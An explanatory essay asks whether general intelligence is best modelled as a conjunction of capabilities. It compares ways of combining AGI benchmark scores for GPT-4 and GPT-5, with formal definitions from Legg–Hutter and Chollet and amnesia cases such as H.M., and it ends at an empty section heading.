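# Is general intelligence a conjunction of capabilities, and does combining them lead to one solution?

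## What does it mean to model general intelligence as a conjunction?

General intelligence is the ability to do well across a wide range of mental tasks. Humans are the usual example, unlike a chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else. Researchers call a machine with human-like breadth an artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they disagree about what would count as one. Some treat general intelligence as a conjunction, meaning that a system has it only if it meets every requirement on a list, such as reasoning, remembering, seeing and getting facts right. A bad enough failure on any one disqualifies the system. People who hold this view often also claim that few designs can meet all the requirements at once, so separate projects should end up with similar systems.

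Both claims need some vocabulary from machine learning. A capability is a kind of task that a system can do to a measurable standard, such as recalling facts or interpreting images. A benchmark is a set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to put a number on a capability. A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a neural network encodes an input. (A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training sets the strengths of the connections.)

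Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the network learns broad knowledge by predicting the next fragment of text, over trillions of fragments. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text, such as good answers to questions or material from one profession. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a reward signal scores each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. After these stages, a model can still score very high on some capabilities and very low on others, which people in the field call jaggedness.

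### An argument in four steps

The argument for the conjunctive view has no canonical statement, and different people hold different parts of it. Assembled, it runs like this:

1. Broad tasks draw on many competences.
2. A serious lack in any one of them causes failure.
3. General intelligence is therefore the possession of all of them at once.
4. Each added requirement narrows the set of systems that qualify.

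*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides much of the support for the opening steps. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues score AI systems on ten domains of human ability, and they write that complex tasks rarely draw on only one. Following a film takes hearing, vision and working memory, and advanced mathematics takes both on-the-spot reasoning and mathematical knowledge. For the second step, they compare a mind to an engine, whose worst part limits its power however well the rest is tuned.

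The second step does not follow from the first, though. A task may draw on three competences and still be doable with two, if one of them can substitute for the third. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe how practitioners use a long context window (the stretch of text a model can consult at once) to make up for missing long-term memory, and search tools to make up for unreliable recall. They call these workarounds "contortions" that create a brittle illusion of generality, and argue that a long context window is not enough for tasks with days or weeks of accumulated material. They may well be right, but the second step then depends on how good the available substitutes are, which can differ from task to task and change as engineering improves.

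Fourati (2025) defends the third step most plainly, in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, using the term "coherent sufficiency" for consistently high competence across all essential faculties, with none so low that it rules out generality. On this definition, a system that fails completely at long-term memory or perception is not general, whatever its average. Hendrycks and colleagues are harder to classify. On their scale, 100% signifies AGI, and a system can reach it only by passing everything, so the requirement for AGI is a conjunction. Below 100%, the score is an equally weighted sum, so a system that could store no new long-term memories could still reach 90%. They give this case as a warning against relying on the total.

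The fourth step, which Hendrycks and colleagues do not argue for, follows from set logic rather than psychology. Let S₁ be the set of possible systems that meet the first requirement, S₂ the set of those that meet the second, and so on. The qualifying systems are those in the intersection S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ, and a new requirement can remove systems from this intersection but never add any.

This is true but rather weak, because it doesn't specify how many designs each requirement rules out. Imagine 1,000 candidate designs, half of which meet any given requirement. If the requirements are independent, about one design will meet ten of them (1,000 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 1). If the same 500 designs meet every requirement, all 500 will remain after ten. The strength of the fourth step therefore depends on whether capabilities tend to occur together, which is an empirical question. Even if only a few designs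 remain, they need not be similar, and if two requirements conflict, there may be no design that meets them all.

### Four ways of combining scores

In logic, "A and B" is true only when both A and B are true. Capabilities come in degrees, so applying this idea to an AI system requires choosing a rule for turning several scores into one verdict. For example, one system might score 90 out of 100 on reasoning, 90 on factual recall and 10 on vision, while another scores 60 on all three.

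| Rule | Model of intelligence | 90, 90, 10 | 60, 60, 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Conjunctive: the weakest capability limits the whole | 10 | 60 |
| Average | Compensatory: strengths make up for weaknesses | 63 | 60 |
| Maximum | Disjunctive: any one capability is enough | 90 | 60 |
| At least two of three above 80 | Disjunctive over sets: any strong pair is enough | Pass | Fail |

The minimum is the graded version of the logical "and", since the lowest score meets a threshold exactly when every score does. Most people use the average by default. The two-of-three rule is stricter than the maximum because it requires some breadth, but the result is the same whichever capability is missing.

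The even system is well ahead under the minimum rule, but the uneven one is slightly ahead under the average rule. More testing would not settle which system is better, because supporters of both rules already agree on the scores.

The minimum and the average also respond differently to improvements. Ten more points in vision would double the first system's minimum, while ten more points in reasoning would not change it. Either improvement would raise the average by 3.3 points. Fourati places the minimum at the strict end of a range of scoring rules and the average near the lenient end. He considers the pure minimum too sparse for practical use because it changes only when the score in the worst domain changes.

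One can reject the average as a measure of generality without adopting the minimum. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) define a model's generality as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks, which is the averaging rule in probabilistic form. They point out that two models can have the same average even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest, so they track how success falls as tasks get harder. They also define generality without assuming that a hidden property called intelligence produces it, so on their account a model can be general without any single internal property that makes it general.

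### What "conjunction" and "convergent" can mean

People who call intelligence a conjunction may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

The definitional claim is that the term "generally intelligent" applies to a system only if it has every capability on the list. Experiments cannot refute a definition, but a definition can be useless, for instance if it excludes people whom everyone regards as intelligent.

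The task claim is that a particular job fails without a particular competence. Experiments can help test this claim, which may hold for some jobs and not others.

The construction claim is that, to get all the capabilities, developers must build or train a separate part for each and join the parts.

Answering questions about a spoken lecture requires both hearing and comprehension, so the task claim holds here. Engineers could build a system that does this by feeding the output of a speech recogniser into a text model, or by training one network directly on audio. The task's demands don't determine which design to use. Whether such a system counts as general if it cannot read a map depends on the definition of general intelligence.

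The construction claim has some support in the case of memory, which Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, discussed with Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. A person can hear a name once and remember it the next day, and can also absorb patterns slowly over a lifetime. Legg called these "quite different optimization targets" and said a comprehensive system should manage both. He could conceive of one system doing so, but he noted that the brain handles them by separate mechanisms. He expected that language models would need a change of architecture, rather than just more scale, to gain the kind of memory they lack. This doesn't imply that every other capability needs its own part too.

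"Convergent" has a similar ambiguity. It can mean that laboratories working separately would arrive at systems with similar behaviour or representations. It can also mean that one network can satisfy all the demands together. Neither implies the other. If thousands of very different networks could each do everything on the list, the demands would be compatible, but laboratories could still arrive at very different systems. Or every laboratory might settle on the same compromise, which leaves the same demand unmet. Legg's remarks about memory concern whether two demands are compatible within one system, so they are not evidence that separate teams will reconcile the two in the same way.

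The argument's narrowing step concerns only how similar the efforts are, and it assumes that at least one system can meet all the demands.

### Two accounts that are not conjunctions

Two of the best-known formal accounts of machine intelligence do without a list of required capabilities.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." To make this precise they use the framework of reinforcement learning. An agent takes actions, and an environment returns observations and a numerical reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Any game, puzzle or test fits this mould, with the reward standing for success. An agent's intelligence is then a weighted sum over all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1:

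Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most.

A sum is a compensatory rule, so an agent can make up for failure in one environment by doing well in others. Earning nothing in an environment of 20 bits lowers its total by at most 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth. Legg and Hutter address the list-of-abilities view in response to a statement by 52 experts that names reasoning, planning, abstract thought and several other abilities. They reply that lacking one of these would leave us "less able" to deal with a wide range of environments, which would reduce our intelligence but not rule it out. They treat intelligence as the effect of such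 capacities and deny that it results from "any specific set of capacities"; a machine might achieve it by means that humans do not have.

Narrow agents still score poorly on this measure. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue excels in one fairly complex environment but fails in nearly all others, so it scores below a crude learner that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed.

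However, *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while this weighting makes an agent's score depend almost completely on those at or below 100. The measure is therefore very different from a conjunction, since an agent could fail at most complex things and lose little of its score. That could be a reason to prefer a conjunction, but it could equally be a reason to choose different weights.

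François Chollet's account measures learning, and gives no credit for skill as such. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines the intelligence of a system as its efficiency at acquiring skills over some scope of tasks. Leaving aside the sum over possible courses of training, each task in the scope contributes roughly

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

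and the system's intelligence is the average of these contributions. Generalisation difficulty is the degree to which the solution that works at test time departs from the simplest one that fitted the training. Priors are the relevant information the system started with, and experience is the relevant new information it received while learning. Other things equal, a system that reaches the same skill after half the exposure scores twice as high on that task. A program with superhuman skill that its developers wrote in by hand would score poorly.

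*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, accepts this sort of efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence but expresses doubt that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it.

Chollet's formula is also an average, so fast learning in one area can offset slow learning in another. He describes general intelligence as a spectrum and "not a binary property". He defines a system's own scope as the tasks it can learn to a sufficient standard, so a task it can never learn is left out and does not lower the average. He comes closest to a conjunction when he requires that a machine and a human both be able to learn the same scope of tasks, up to a fixed threshold of skill, before their efficiency can be meaningfully compared. That all-or-nothing condition applies to the comparison and is not part of his definition of intelligence.

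Chollet also points out that humans are specialists. They handle shape puzzles well in two dimensions, worse in three, and hardly at all in four. They are good at finding a short route through a handful of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. A conjunction over every conceivable task would therefore exclude humans, the only clear example of general intelligence. The list has to stop somewhere, and the obvious limit is tasks that people can do.

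Legg has since moved towards the same reference point and come close to treating general intelligence as a conjunction. The weights in the 2007 formula depend on an arbitrary choice of reference computer, which he told Patel was an unresolved problem. Human intelligence in a human-like environment seemed to him the most natural reference. Asked what would convince him that a machine had reached human level, he said that it would have to do many different things and have no gaps, even when people looked for them. In December 2025 he described a similar test on Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, a system would have to pass all typical human cognitive tasks, and teams with full access to it would then have to search for months without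 finding a weak point.

Legg's wording has not always been that strict. In a social media post, he asks for better than typical human performance on "virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can do. Marcus, who also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, quotes the post in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* and objects that it moves the goalposts. It certainly changes the rule, because a machine with one weak point fails under "all" but could pass under "virtually all". The looser wording works more like the two-of-three rule with a much longer list, and it doesn't specify how many gaps a general intelligence may have or whether long-term memory could be one of them.

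## How should scores on separate capabilities be combined?

The choice between an average and a minimum matters most for systems with very uneven scores across capabilities. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues published such scores for OpenAI's language models GPT-4 and GPT-5. Their paper gives each model a single total, and Fourati's reanalysis of the same scores gives much lower totals.

### Ten domains and an average

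Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They based their list of required abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Psychologists built this theory from over a century of test results, mainly using factor analysis, which groups tests by how closely people's scores on them correlate. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities and gave each a tenth of the total score.

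| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several constraints | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just watched | 20 | 40 |
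| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage in 60 seconds | 30 | 30 |
| **Average** | | **27** | **57** |

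Some accounts give GPT-5 a total of 58% because of an error in an earlier version of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper. The summary table listed 5 of 10 points for GPT-5's working memory, but the points in the detailed table add up to 4 (two for text, one for images and one for combining the senses). The current version lists 4 points and a total of 57%. Fourati used the earlier figures.

The framework specifies tasks but no fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a model by hand with the best tests available. This makes it harder for a developer to train on the answers. It also makes the scores coarse, since the published tables award whole points and each domain is worth only ten.

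Even with equal weights, the choice of domains determines which abilities count most. Three of the ten domains concern memory. Weak image processing also lowers GPT-5's scores in several domains, according to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). (Khoja is a co-author of the definition.) GPT-5's working memory is at least as good as a person's for text but not for images, it is slow at some visual tasks, and its remaining reasoning errors come mainly from visual puzzles. Counting visual processing itself, this one weakness therefore lowers four scores.

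An average also becomes stricter as the required total rises. The other nine domains can contribute at most 90 points, so a system with a total of T% must score at least 10T − 900 percent in its worst domain. That minimum is 0% for a total of 90%, 50% for 95%, and 90% for 99%. Khoja puts the chance of a publicly released model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. Such a model would need more than half the points for long-term memory storage, the one domain where GPT-5 scores 0, so his forecast depends on a large improvement there.

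In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework co-authored by Legg, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) do not combine scores into a total. They use their own list of ten faculties, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). For each faculty, they propose reporting the share of a representative sample of adults that a system outperforms. They consider the coverage of existing tests too uneven for this, and the profiles they show are hypothetical.

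Reporting a profile of separate scores only postpones the choice of a rule for combining them. Burnell and colleagues describe three cases, including a system above the human median in all ten faculties and a system at the 99th percentile in all ten. Both conditions depend on the system's lowest percentile. Half the human sample falls below the median on any one faculty, so at most half of people could meet even the easier condition, and fewer would unless the same people scored above the median in all ten. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a significant weakness in any faculty will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. This hypothesis is testable, but they have not tested it yet.

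The two groups also disagree about what to score. Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues count a search tool as a workaround. The two groups could therefore give the same product different memory scores, even before choosing how to combine scores.

### From the average to the weakest score

Fourati objects to the average because it is compensatory. His alternative uses a family of averages known as power means, which have an adjustable exponent p. For n scores s₁ to sₙ:

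Mₚ = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

That is, raise each score to the power p, take the ordinary average, and then undo the power. Four values of p are especially useful:

- p = 1 gives the ordinary (arithmetic) average.
- p = 0 gives the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root. (The formula itself fails at zero, but its results approach this value as p approaches zero.)
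- p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals and then takes the reciprocal of the result. Low scores have large reciprocals, so they dominate.
- As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the minimum.

The earlier system with scores of 90, 90 and 10 has a power mean of 63 at p = 1, 43 at p = 0 and 25 at p = −1, and its mean approaches 10 as p falls further. The earlier system that scores 60 on everything has a power mean of 60 at every p.

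Fourati averages the power mean over all exponents from p = −1 to p = 1 rather than choosing one. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

He chose this range because of how the scores behave. The harmonic mean already barely responds to improvements outside the weakest domain, and he considers the ordinary average too generous because it can exceed 50% when one domain is near zero. These are sensible reasons when designing a metric, but they don't show that a power mean in this range predicts what a system can do.

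### One zero decides much of the result

The geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, and GPT-5 scores zero for long-term memory storage. To avoid a mean of zero, Fourati replaces any score below 0.000001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with 0.000001.

The calculation is short enough to do by hand. On the earlier figures, GPT-5's nine non-zero scores multiply to

0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 0.00907

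Multiplying by the floor gives 0.00000000907, whose tenth root is about 0.157. This matches the 16% in Fourati's table, although he writes that the geometric mean collapses to near zero for both models.

Other floors give very different answers:

| Value used in place of the zero (out of 100) | GPT-5, geometric mean | GPT-5, area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0 | 0% | 22% |
| 0.000001 | 10% | 23% |
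| 0.0001 (Fourati's choice) | 16% | 24% |
| 1 | 39% | 36% |

The second row matters because Fourati's appendix uses the same floor, 0.000001, with scores that run from 0 to 100. The floor is therefore a hundred times lower relative to the scale, but it does no harm there because none of those scores is zero.

Fourati describes the floor as a minimal competence threshold or as the noise in the measurement. If it represents noise, a ten-thousandth of a point is far too small for scores that move in steps of ten. Hendrycks and colleagues describe long-term memory storage as "near 0%" in their discussion. Their grading could not distinguish a system that retains nothing from one that retains one thing in a hundred, but the geometric mean is 16% for the first and 39% for the second.

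The area under the curve is steadier, because the part of the curve above p = 0 depends much less on the floor. The comparison between the models is steadier still, since with a floor of one point, GPT-4 rises to about 12% and GPT-5 to about 36%, so GPT-5 still scores about three times as high. Fourati's method is therefore fairly reliable for showing that GPT-5 is well ahead of GPT-4, but less reliable for measuring how far GPT-5 is from 100%.

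Grouping capabilities differently has a similar effect. Hendrycks and colleagues score the storage and retrieval of long-term memories separately, whereas Burnell and colleagues define a single memory faculty that covers both. Averaging GPT-5's 0 and 40 into one memory score of 20 leaves nine domains and no zero. The geometric mean then rises from 16% to 55%, while the ordinary average rises only from 58% to 62%. However, Burnell and colleagues also have a separate faculty for learning, where much the same weakness might appear again.

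In an appendix, Fourati also applies the geometric mean to the narrow abilities within each domain. This lowers GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning from 70% to 19% with the original weights, or to about 5% without them. He concludes that the published domain scores are inflated and that even 24% is an upper bound.

However, the same method lowers GPT-4's general knowledge score from 80% to 6%. GPT-4 earned full marks for common sense, science, social science and history but none for culture, a category that includes current affairs and celebrities. Few people would say that someone with those marks knows almost nothing. A supporter of strict rules could reasonably answer that culture is not essential in the way that memory is, but then the result depends much more on judging what is essential than on the formula.

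### Does the stricter score agree with other tests?

Fourati supports his measure by comparing its scores with results on other benchmarks. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require the solver to infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Those scores are closer to 24% than to 58%. He also compares GPT-4's 7% with its score of roughly 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning questions. He takes this as a sign that his measure captures the ability to sustain competence across domains.

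This evidence is thin because it covers only two models, each tested on a different benchmark. The percentages also measure different things, since one is a share of human-level ability across ten domains and the other is a share of puzzles solved. Average people solve 60% of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post from April 2025, so 18% on that test is nearly a third of an ordinary person's score. Almost any harsh scoring rule or hard test will produce low numbers.

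Fourati's appendix contains a case less favourable to his measure. He applies the measure to 17 public benchmarks and gets 67% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2. The ordinary average of the 17 scores is 72%. With no scores at or near zero, the two methods give similar results, both more than twice the ARC-AGI-2 score.

The same appendix shows how a strict rule can make a hard test look like a weak ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 averages 58% on the 17 benchmarks, but its harmonic mean is only 11%. Much of the difference comes from one benchmark of very difficult math contest problems, on which GPT-5.1 scored 1%. Without it, the harmonic mean would be 28%. Most well-educated adults would presumably do very badly on those problems too. The domain scores of Hendrycks and colleagues at least avoid this issue, because they measure each ability against a human standard.

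ARC-AGI-2 scores have also risen quickly. There's An AI For That, a directory of AI products, lists developers' own figures of 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and 85.0% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. If Fourati's measure still agreed with the benchmark, GPT-5.5 would have to score about 85% on Fourati's measure too. A system with a zero in any domain can't do that, because even perfect scores in the other nine would give it an area under the curve of about 38%. So either GPT-5.5 had gained a substantial ability to store long-term memories or the measure no longer agreed with the benchmark.

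Domain scores for GPT-5.5 would show which, but none seem to exist. In August 2026 the project site of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Evidence on the weaker domains is scattered and mostly indirect:

- **Vision improved between GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, and GPT-5.** Khoja and Hiscott report a rise from 43.8% to 70.8% on part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning on which people average 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests memory for places, the score rose from 38.8% to 59.7%, still below the human average. On judging whether events in a video are physically possible, the best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance.
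- **Recall of facts improved more than restraint.** Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy it had recorded on its test of factual knowledge. GPT-5.5 still trailed the best models on hallucination (stating false information as fact), and most of its gain over GPT-5.4 came from knowing more.
- **Long-term memory storage is the biggest unknown.** In October 2025 Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to fix the other gaps but thought this one needed a breakthrough, because developers freeze a model's connections after training. The scores above don't reveal whether that breakthrough has happened.

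Some scores in the weaker domains have therefore risen, but there is no evidence that they have all kept pace with ARC-AGI-2. Choosing a different benchmark would also have completely changed the comparison. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with unfamiliar interactive games. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a blog post by ddxgz, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on it, within weeks of scoring 85% on ARC-AGI-2. Scores vary so much that one can find a benchmark to match almost any summary score.

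### Why a low score is not evidence of a bottleneck

Fourati's argument for a strict rule starts from the premise that abilities depend on one another. He cites research finding that limits on working memory or processing speed hold back people's reasoning, and that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others. Whether AI models show the same pattern, and why, are separate questions. If abilities do depend on one another, a strict rule is a sensible way to summarise a profile of scores.

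But the results of applying the rule can't support the premise. Fourati reads the steep fall of GPT-5's curve at low values of p as a sign that weaknesses in memory and reasoning "act as system-wide bottlenecks". The power mean of any set of positive scores that are not all equal falls as p falls, whatever the scores measure. A steep curve means that the scores are very unequal, which the table of domain scores already showed.

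His simulated successor to GPT-5 has the same problem. Fourati raises only the long-term memory storage score, from 0% to 30%. The ordinary average rises by three points, while the area under the curve rises from 24% to about 55%. He writes that this "highlights the non-compensatory structure of general intelligence", but it illustrates the structure of his formula. If long-term memory limited the other abilities, one would expect some of the other nine scores to improve as well, but the simulation holds them fixed.

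A better test would change only one of a task's demands. Khoja and Hiscott describe such a comparison using Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which the solver completes a pattern of shapes. When testers described the puzzles in text, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher than with the original images, and beat most people. In a similar experiment, an engineer enlarged the puzzles in an ARC-AGI benchmark without changing their logic, and the models' performance dropped sharply. Khoja and Hiscott infer that these models struggled mainly with seeing the puzzles rather than reasoning about them.

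This is evidence that a weakness in one capability can hold back performance on a task that seems to test another. It also complicates the conjunctive view, because a system doesn't need good vision to solve these puzzles if someone else describes them in writing.

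## Can a mind be general while lacking one capability?

Brain damage sometimes removes one capability and leaves most of the others in place. If people with such damage are still generally intelligent, that capability was not necessary for general intelligence, at least in them. Memory is the best-studied example, and it is highly relevant to AI because GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

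### Losing memory as an adult

Henry Molaison, whom the scientific literature calls H.M., had such severe epilepsy that by age 27 he could not work. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of the temporal lobe on both sides of H.M.'s brain, including part of the hippocampus, which helps form new memories. The seizures became less disabling, but from then on H.M. forgot events almost as fast as they happened.

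*Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reports tests of H.M. 19 months after his operation. His IQ was 112, up from 104 before surgery (the average is 100). A large set of tests found no deficit in perception, abstract thinking or reasoning, but his memory quotient, a score on a similar scale, was only 67. He thought it was still 1953, and he denied having had a conversation that had ended just before he entered the room. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* shows that his IQ stayed high, at 116 at age 44 and 112 in his early seventies. It also reports problems with his language, so memory may not have been his only loss.

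H.M. kept some kinds of memory. He could repeat six or seven digits, as most people can, and hold a three-digit number in mind for 15 minutes by rehearsing it continuously. Once something distracted him, he forgot the whole episode. He also learned to trace a star while seeing it only in a mirror, as Squire (2009) recounts in *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience*. He kept this skill over three days, although he didn't remember having done the task before.

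New facts were much harder for him to learn. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (Duff, Covington and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which H.M. and seven other people studied eight uncommon words, such as "quotidian". The others needed about seven trials on average. H.M. had learned none of the words when the experimenters stopped after 20 trials, and by one estimate he would have needed 335. A later study found that he knew something about people who had become famous since his operation, but only a fraction of what others knew.

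H.M. kept an above-average IQ for more than 40 years with very little ability to store new facts or events. If IQ is a fair measure of general intelligence, then general intelligence does not require that ability.

### Losing memory at birth

A defender of the conjunctive view can reply that H.M. had learned to speak, read and calculate before his operation, so long-term memory might be necessary for acquiring general intelligence but not for keeping it. People with developmental amnesia, which results from damage to the hippocampus at birth or in early childhood, provide a better test.

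Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three such people in 1997. *Slowly learned but not forgotten* summarises the findings: all three had reached normal levels of intelligence, literacy and general knowledge, but had great difficulty remembering specific events. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) reports on a larger group of 18 people, whose hippocampi were 28% to 62% smaller than normal. Their average memory quotient was 61, compared with 108 for similar people without the condition, but their working memory, literacy and numeracy were all normal.

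The table compares this group with H.M. and two other patients. D.C., a doctor, had an operation similar to H.M.'s to treat psychosis. After six weeks in one hospital, he thought he had arrived the night before. *Refining understanding of working memory buffers through the construct of binding* describes KA, who was deprived of oxygen at birth. He repeats himself without noticing and cannot find his way in unfamiliar places.

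| People tested | When the damage occurred | IQ | Memory quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.M. | Age 27 | 112 | 67 |
| D.C. | Adulthood | 122 | 70 |
| 18 people with developmental amnesia (average) | Mostly around birth | 95 | 61 |
| KA | Birth | 97 | 53 |

A memory quotient of 61 is in roughly the lowest 1% of the population. Under the minimum rule, someone with that score and an IQ of 95 ranks level with someone who scores 61 on everything, including reasoning and language. Few people would judge their general intelligence to be equal.

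But the early cases don't settle the question, because people with developmental amnesia can still learn facts. Jon keeps up with world events through newspapers and television news. Valentine, an 18-year-old, was as good as others her age at recalling facts about her own life, such as her teachers' names, but recalled fewer events. Elward and Vargha-Khadem compare them with PS, who suffered similar damage at 40. She kept her old vocabulary but did poorly on words that had come into use and people who had become famous since her injury. Elward and Vargha-Khadem suggest that a very young brain can reorganise itself to learn facts in another way.

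Duff and colleagues argue that the hippocampus is necessary for learning facts as well as for remembering events. They say researchers gradually shifted from asking whether people with amnesia learn facts normally to asking whether they can learn any at all. Many can learn some facts with special teaching methods, but they learn slowly (one patient needed 48 trials where other people needed four) and often can't apply the knowledge flexibly. This dispute matters less to the question of necessity than to neuroscience, because the group of 18 did reach a normal vocabulary, however they learned it.

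These cases are good evidence that a mind can be general with very poor memory for events. They don't show that a mind can become general without any way to store new knowledge, because H.M.'s severe memory loss began in adulthood, and developmental amnesia, which begins early, is only partial. It is hard to see how anyone could become generally intelligent that way, since a child who retained nothing would never learn a language.

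A trained language model is more like H.M. than like a newborn, because it acquired its knowledge in pretraining, before its developers froze its connections. A score of zero for storing new memories is therefore weak evidence about the abilities it already has, but strong evidence about what it can learn from then on.

### What a normal IQ leaves out

So far, this argument has relied on IQ, which may be a poor measure of what these people lost. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) describes K.M., a 27-year-old whose IQ rose from 83 to 94 after both his frontal lobes were removed to treat his epilepsy. Donald Hebb and Wilder Penfield, who reported the case, concluded that intelligence tests were failing to detect the damage, not that people can manage without frontal lobes. They suggested studying how such patients learn in social situations, adapt to drastic change and organise their own affairs.

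The same could be true of memory. An IQ test is a series of short tasks that an examiner explains one at a time, so someone can do well without remembering the previous day or planning the next one. The loss is much more obvious in daily life. Children and adolescents with developmental amnesia depend heavily on relatives and teachers and don't become as independent as others their age, according to *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia*. One patient in *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* had a verbal IQ of 116 but had to abandon his PhD because of his memory after an illness damaged his hippocampi.

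His case supports the task claim but not the definitional one, since hardly anyone would say that he had stopped being generally intelligent.

The published cases are also a selective sample, because researchers write most about patients who have lost one ability and kept the others largely intact. *Over a Century of Study and Still Misunderstood* reports on nine people with Wernicke–Korsakoff syndrome, a brain disorder caused by a lack of vitamin B1 that often damages memory. Their average IQ was 86 and their average delayed memory score was 74, a gap that was not statistically significant in such a small sample. A single patient who still reasons well after severe memory loss shows that this can happen, but not how often it does.

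The degree of loss seems to matter too. A.Z., another of Scoville and Milner's patients, had an IQ of 96 and a milder memory problem than H.M. She could not learn any unfamiliar word pairs, and she forgot one story after hearing a second. Yet she could give the address of a house where she had worked for only two days, and she earned her living as a domestic worker. She differed from H.M. in many other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some jobs require a certain minimum of memory and not much more.

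### Other senses and other people

People blind from birth are generally intelligent, though they lack a capability that makes up a tenth of the total score in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. They can read by touch and learn the layout of a place by walking through it. Some adults with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can still do arithmetic or play chess. Aphasia is weaker evidence than blindness from birth because most of these adults, like H.M., had used the missing capability for decades before they lost it, whereas people born blind never had sight to learn from.

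One could object that blind people aren't missing anything essential, because touch and hearing fill the gap. That is largely true, but it changes the claim. If touch can stand in for sight, the real requirement is some way of finding out what is where, and sight is only one way to meet it. The list then looks less like

sight AND memory for events AND reasoning

and more like

(sight OR touch OR hearing) AND (memory for events OR memory for facts) AND reasoning.

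This model is still a conjunction, but of needs rather than capabilities, and a system can meet some needs in more than one way. The human cases don't support a purely disjunctive model, in which any one capability is enough, because nobody gets by on touch alone. The two-of-three rule is closer, but it treats every capability as equally replaceable, when touch can replace sight much better than it can replace reasoning.

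Substitutes usually have drawbacks. A person cannot perceive colour or a distant mountain by touch. Learning facts without remembering events is slower, at least at first. When researchers showed Jon old newsreels, he recalled much less after one viewing than two people of the same age and IQ did. This slower learning would lower his score on Chollet's measure of intelligence.

Other people can also make up for a missing capability. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that H.M. received explicit verbal instructions each time he did the mirror-drawing task. He retained the movements, while the experimenters remembered what he was supposed to do. His success depended partly on them, much as a child with developmental amnesia depends partly on parents and teachers in daily life. Even if the family as a whole lacks nothing, the child still lacks a capability, and this becomes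 clear when the others are away.

### When a tool replaces a capability

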